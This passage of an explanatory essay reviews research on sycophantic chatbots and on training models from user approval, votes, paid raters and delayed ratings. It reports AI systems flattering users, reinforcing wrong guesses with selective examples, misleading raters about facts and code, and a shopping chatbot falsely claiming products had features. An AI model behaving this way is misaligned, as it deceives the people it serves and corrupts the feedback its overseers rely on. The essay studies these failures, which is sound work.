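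In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When choosing which to continue with, 54.6% preferred the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. Both reasons may be sincere, but only the second is about the quality of the advice. A developer who gave everyone the most popular style would also be going against the preferences of the other 45%.

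The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those assigned a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the affirming chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. The effect is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory, but it suggests that approval can stay high while something the person cares about gets a little worse.

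Flattery can also keep people from discovering that they are wrong. In an experiment described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind some numbers, which was that they were all even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among people who used an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the user's guess. Suppose someone guesses "multiples of four". Seeing 8, 12 and 20 will make them more confident, but they would discover their mistake if they saw 6. A chatbot can therefore mislead people with true examples, and a satisfied user has no reason to complain.

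The most recent experiment found a limit to how much users like flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no instructions and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When simulated users pressed it to accept wrong answers, the objective version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In two studies, about 400 people then discussed policy with one of the four versions or got its comments on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test.

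Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were. Agreeable replies therefore do not always cause measurable harm. The evidence of harm is clearest for personal conflicts, where people have the most reason to want someone on their side.

### What platform votes reward

Developers could also learn from the votes people give each other's answers online. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked the answers to each question by votes. A language model then scored a sample of the answers for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (appeals to emotions and values) and expression (striking or memorable wording).

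Answers with more votes tended to score higher on affect and expression and slightly lower on logic. When the researchers asked language models to write answers that would attract more engagement, the models instead added evidence, explanations and step-by-step arguments. Models trained on votes might therefore learn to write more moving and quotable answers, which could suit a question about grief but would work poorly for explaining a tax form.

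Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signs of engagement rather than direct measures of preference, because votes also depend on how many people see an answer and for how long. Ranking answers within a question removes the effect of traffic differences between questions, but an early answer can still get more votes than a better, later one. People may also vote for an answer because it was funny, true or in line with their own views. Someone might upvote a dramatic story about an illness and still want their own doctor to be dry and precise.

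By contrast, a hundred people were shown AI-written answers side by side with real ones from the platforms and asked which they would like or endorse. They chose the unedited AI answers 60.4% of the time, even though these were heavier on logic and lighter on affect and expression than the real answers. The voters and the people making these comparisons were different people, so taste may account for part of the difference. Even so, a developer could draw opposite conclusions about style from the votes and the comparisons, though both are sincere.

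### Paid raters like agreement too

This makes paid raters a better source only if they resist flattery, and they often don't. Naveed and Fain cite earlier work in which people preferred replies that agreed with the user, even when those replies were no more truthful. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on outside raters' judgments led models to mislead those raters about facts and code. They warn that any form of feedback can be exploited to some degree.

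Cheng and colleagues' two experiments allow a rough comparison. Participants in the first spoke for someone else, much as a rater does when playing a user, while those in the second discussed their own lives. Both groups rated the supportive replies about 9% higher for quality. The experiments differed in other ways, since one used a single written reply and the other a live conversation, but they give no sign that having a real stake in the conflict changed how favorably people rated flattery.

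Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over someone's judgment, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to pick the best. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the average reply. That is better than users' clicks would suggest, but it means the reward model did little to steer replies away from disempowerment. The two results are not directly comparable, because the reward model was tested on invented prompts, while the clicks came from real conversations. The reward model's neutrality may be due more to the standard Anthropic set than to who supplied the ratings.

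Outside raters have one potential advantage over users: a developer can give them time and instructions to check whether a reply is true. Users, however, find out what happened after they took the advice.

### Asking again later

Supporters of organic feedback can therefore accept that immediate approval is a poor guide and propose asking users later. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this with a shopping chatbot. They trained one Llama model on ratings that another language model gave right after a conversation, and a second on ratings it gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots, rated it, learned whether their purchase met their needs and rated it again. Buyers could also return their purchases, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

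| Ratings used in training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Later rating (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People's immediate ratings hardly distinguished a chatbot that helped them from one that had learned to mislead them by claiming that products had features they lacked. Basing ratings on a simulated outcome removes the incentive to mislead, provided the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the chatbot cannot improve its score by distorting the customer's expectations.

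This is good evidence that later ratings are more informative, but not that sincere ones are. The shoppers were playing a role, with needs assigned by the researchers, yet their performed feedback became far more informative once they knew the outcome. The test also had a factual answer that was available immediately. Advice about leaving a job may take years to prove right or wrong, and the person never sees how the alternative would have gone.

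Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected later ratings from people using chatbots for their own purposes. They built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping, and asks again when it detects a related email, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust fell in 32 pairs and rose in eight, while ratings of relevance fell in 36 and rose in 18. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, and then learned that the policy had been repealed.

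The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the changes in the other four qualities were not significant. With five independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The questions may also have changed people's minds, since one participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed them. Most of the conversations were about homework, where people discover a wrong answer sooner than they would in advice about a marriage. The researchers present the study as a demonstration that the method works, and they did not train a model on the ratings.

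Waiting to collect ratings has limits that a larger study would not remove. It does not help when people still hold a false belief, and people can also regret good advice, for example if they lose a friend after an honest admission. A later rating is most useful when the person has since learned something from a source other than the chatbot.

### Combining approval with other measures

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes to track changes in users over time, such as a loss of skills, and to convert them into rewards or limits for training. A limit has an advantage over another reward because no amount of approval can outweigh it. But a developer who limits how much a model may increase users' dependence on it has to decide how much is too much, and can't work that out from thumbs-up clicks. Similarly, OpenAI has promised to weigh long-term satisfaction, but neither of its accounts explains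 how the company would measure it.

The other option is to combine users' signals with written principles. OpenAI did this before the GPT-4o update. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI used clicks to teach models how to apply it. The principles were evidently not enough, since the combined rewards could still favour flattery. Peng and colleagues went further and overrode users who complained about proper refusals, but this made their reward model less helpful on harmless requests.

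Combining approval with principles is a sensible way to train a chatbot, but it abandons the claim that a model should learn the values users express. Users' reactions become evidence about how to serve them, within limits that don't come from those reactions. The view that an assistant should meet the standards of its role treats reactions in much the same way. The limits matter most for people outside the conversation. The woman who wrote to her brother could report her own regret the next day, but the developer would learn that her brother was hurt only if she mentioned it. A principle about the people her messages affect would apply even if she didn't.
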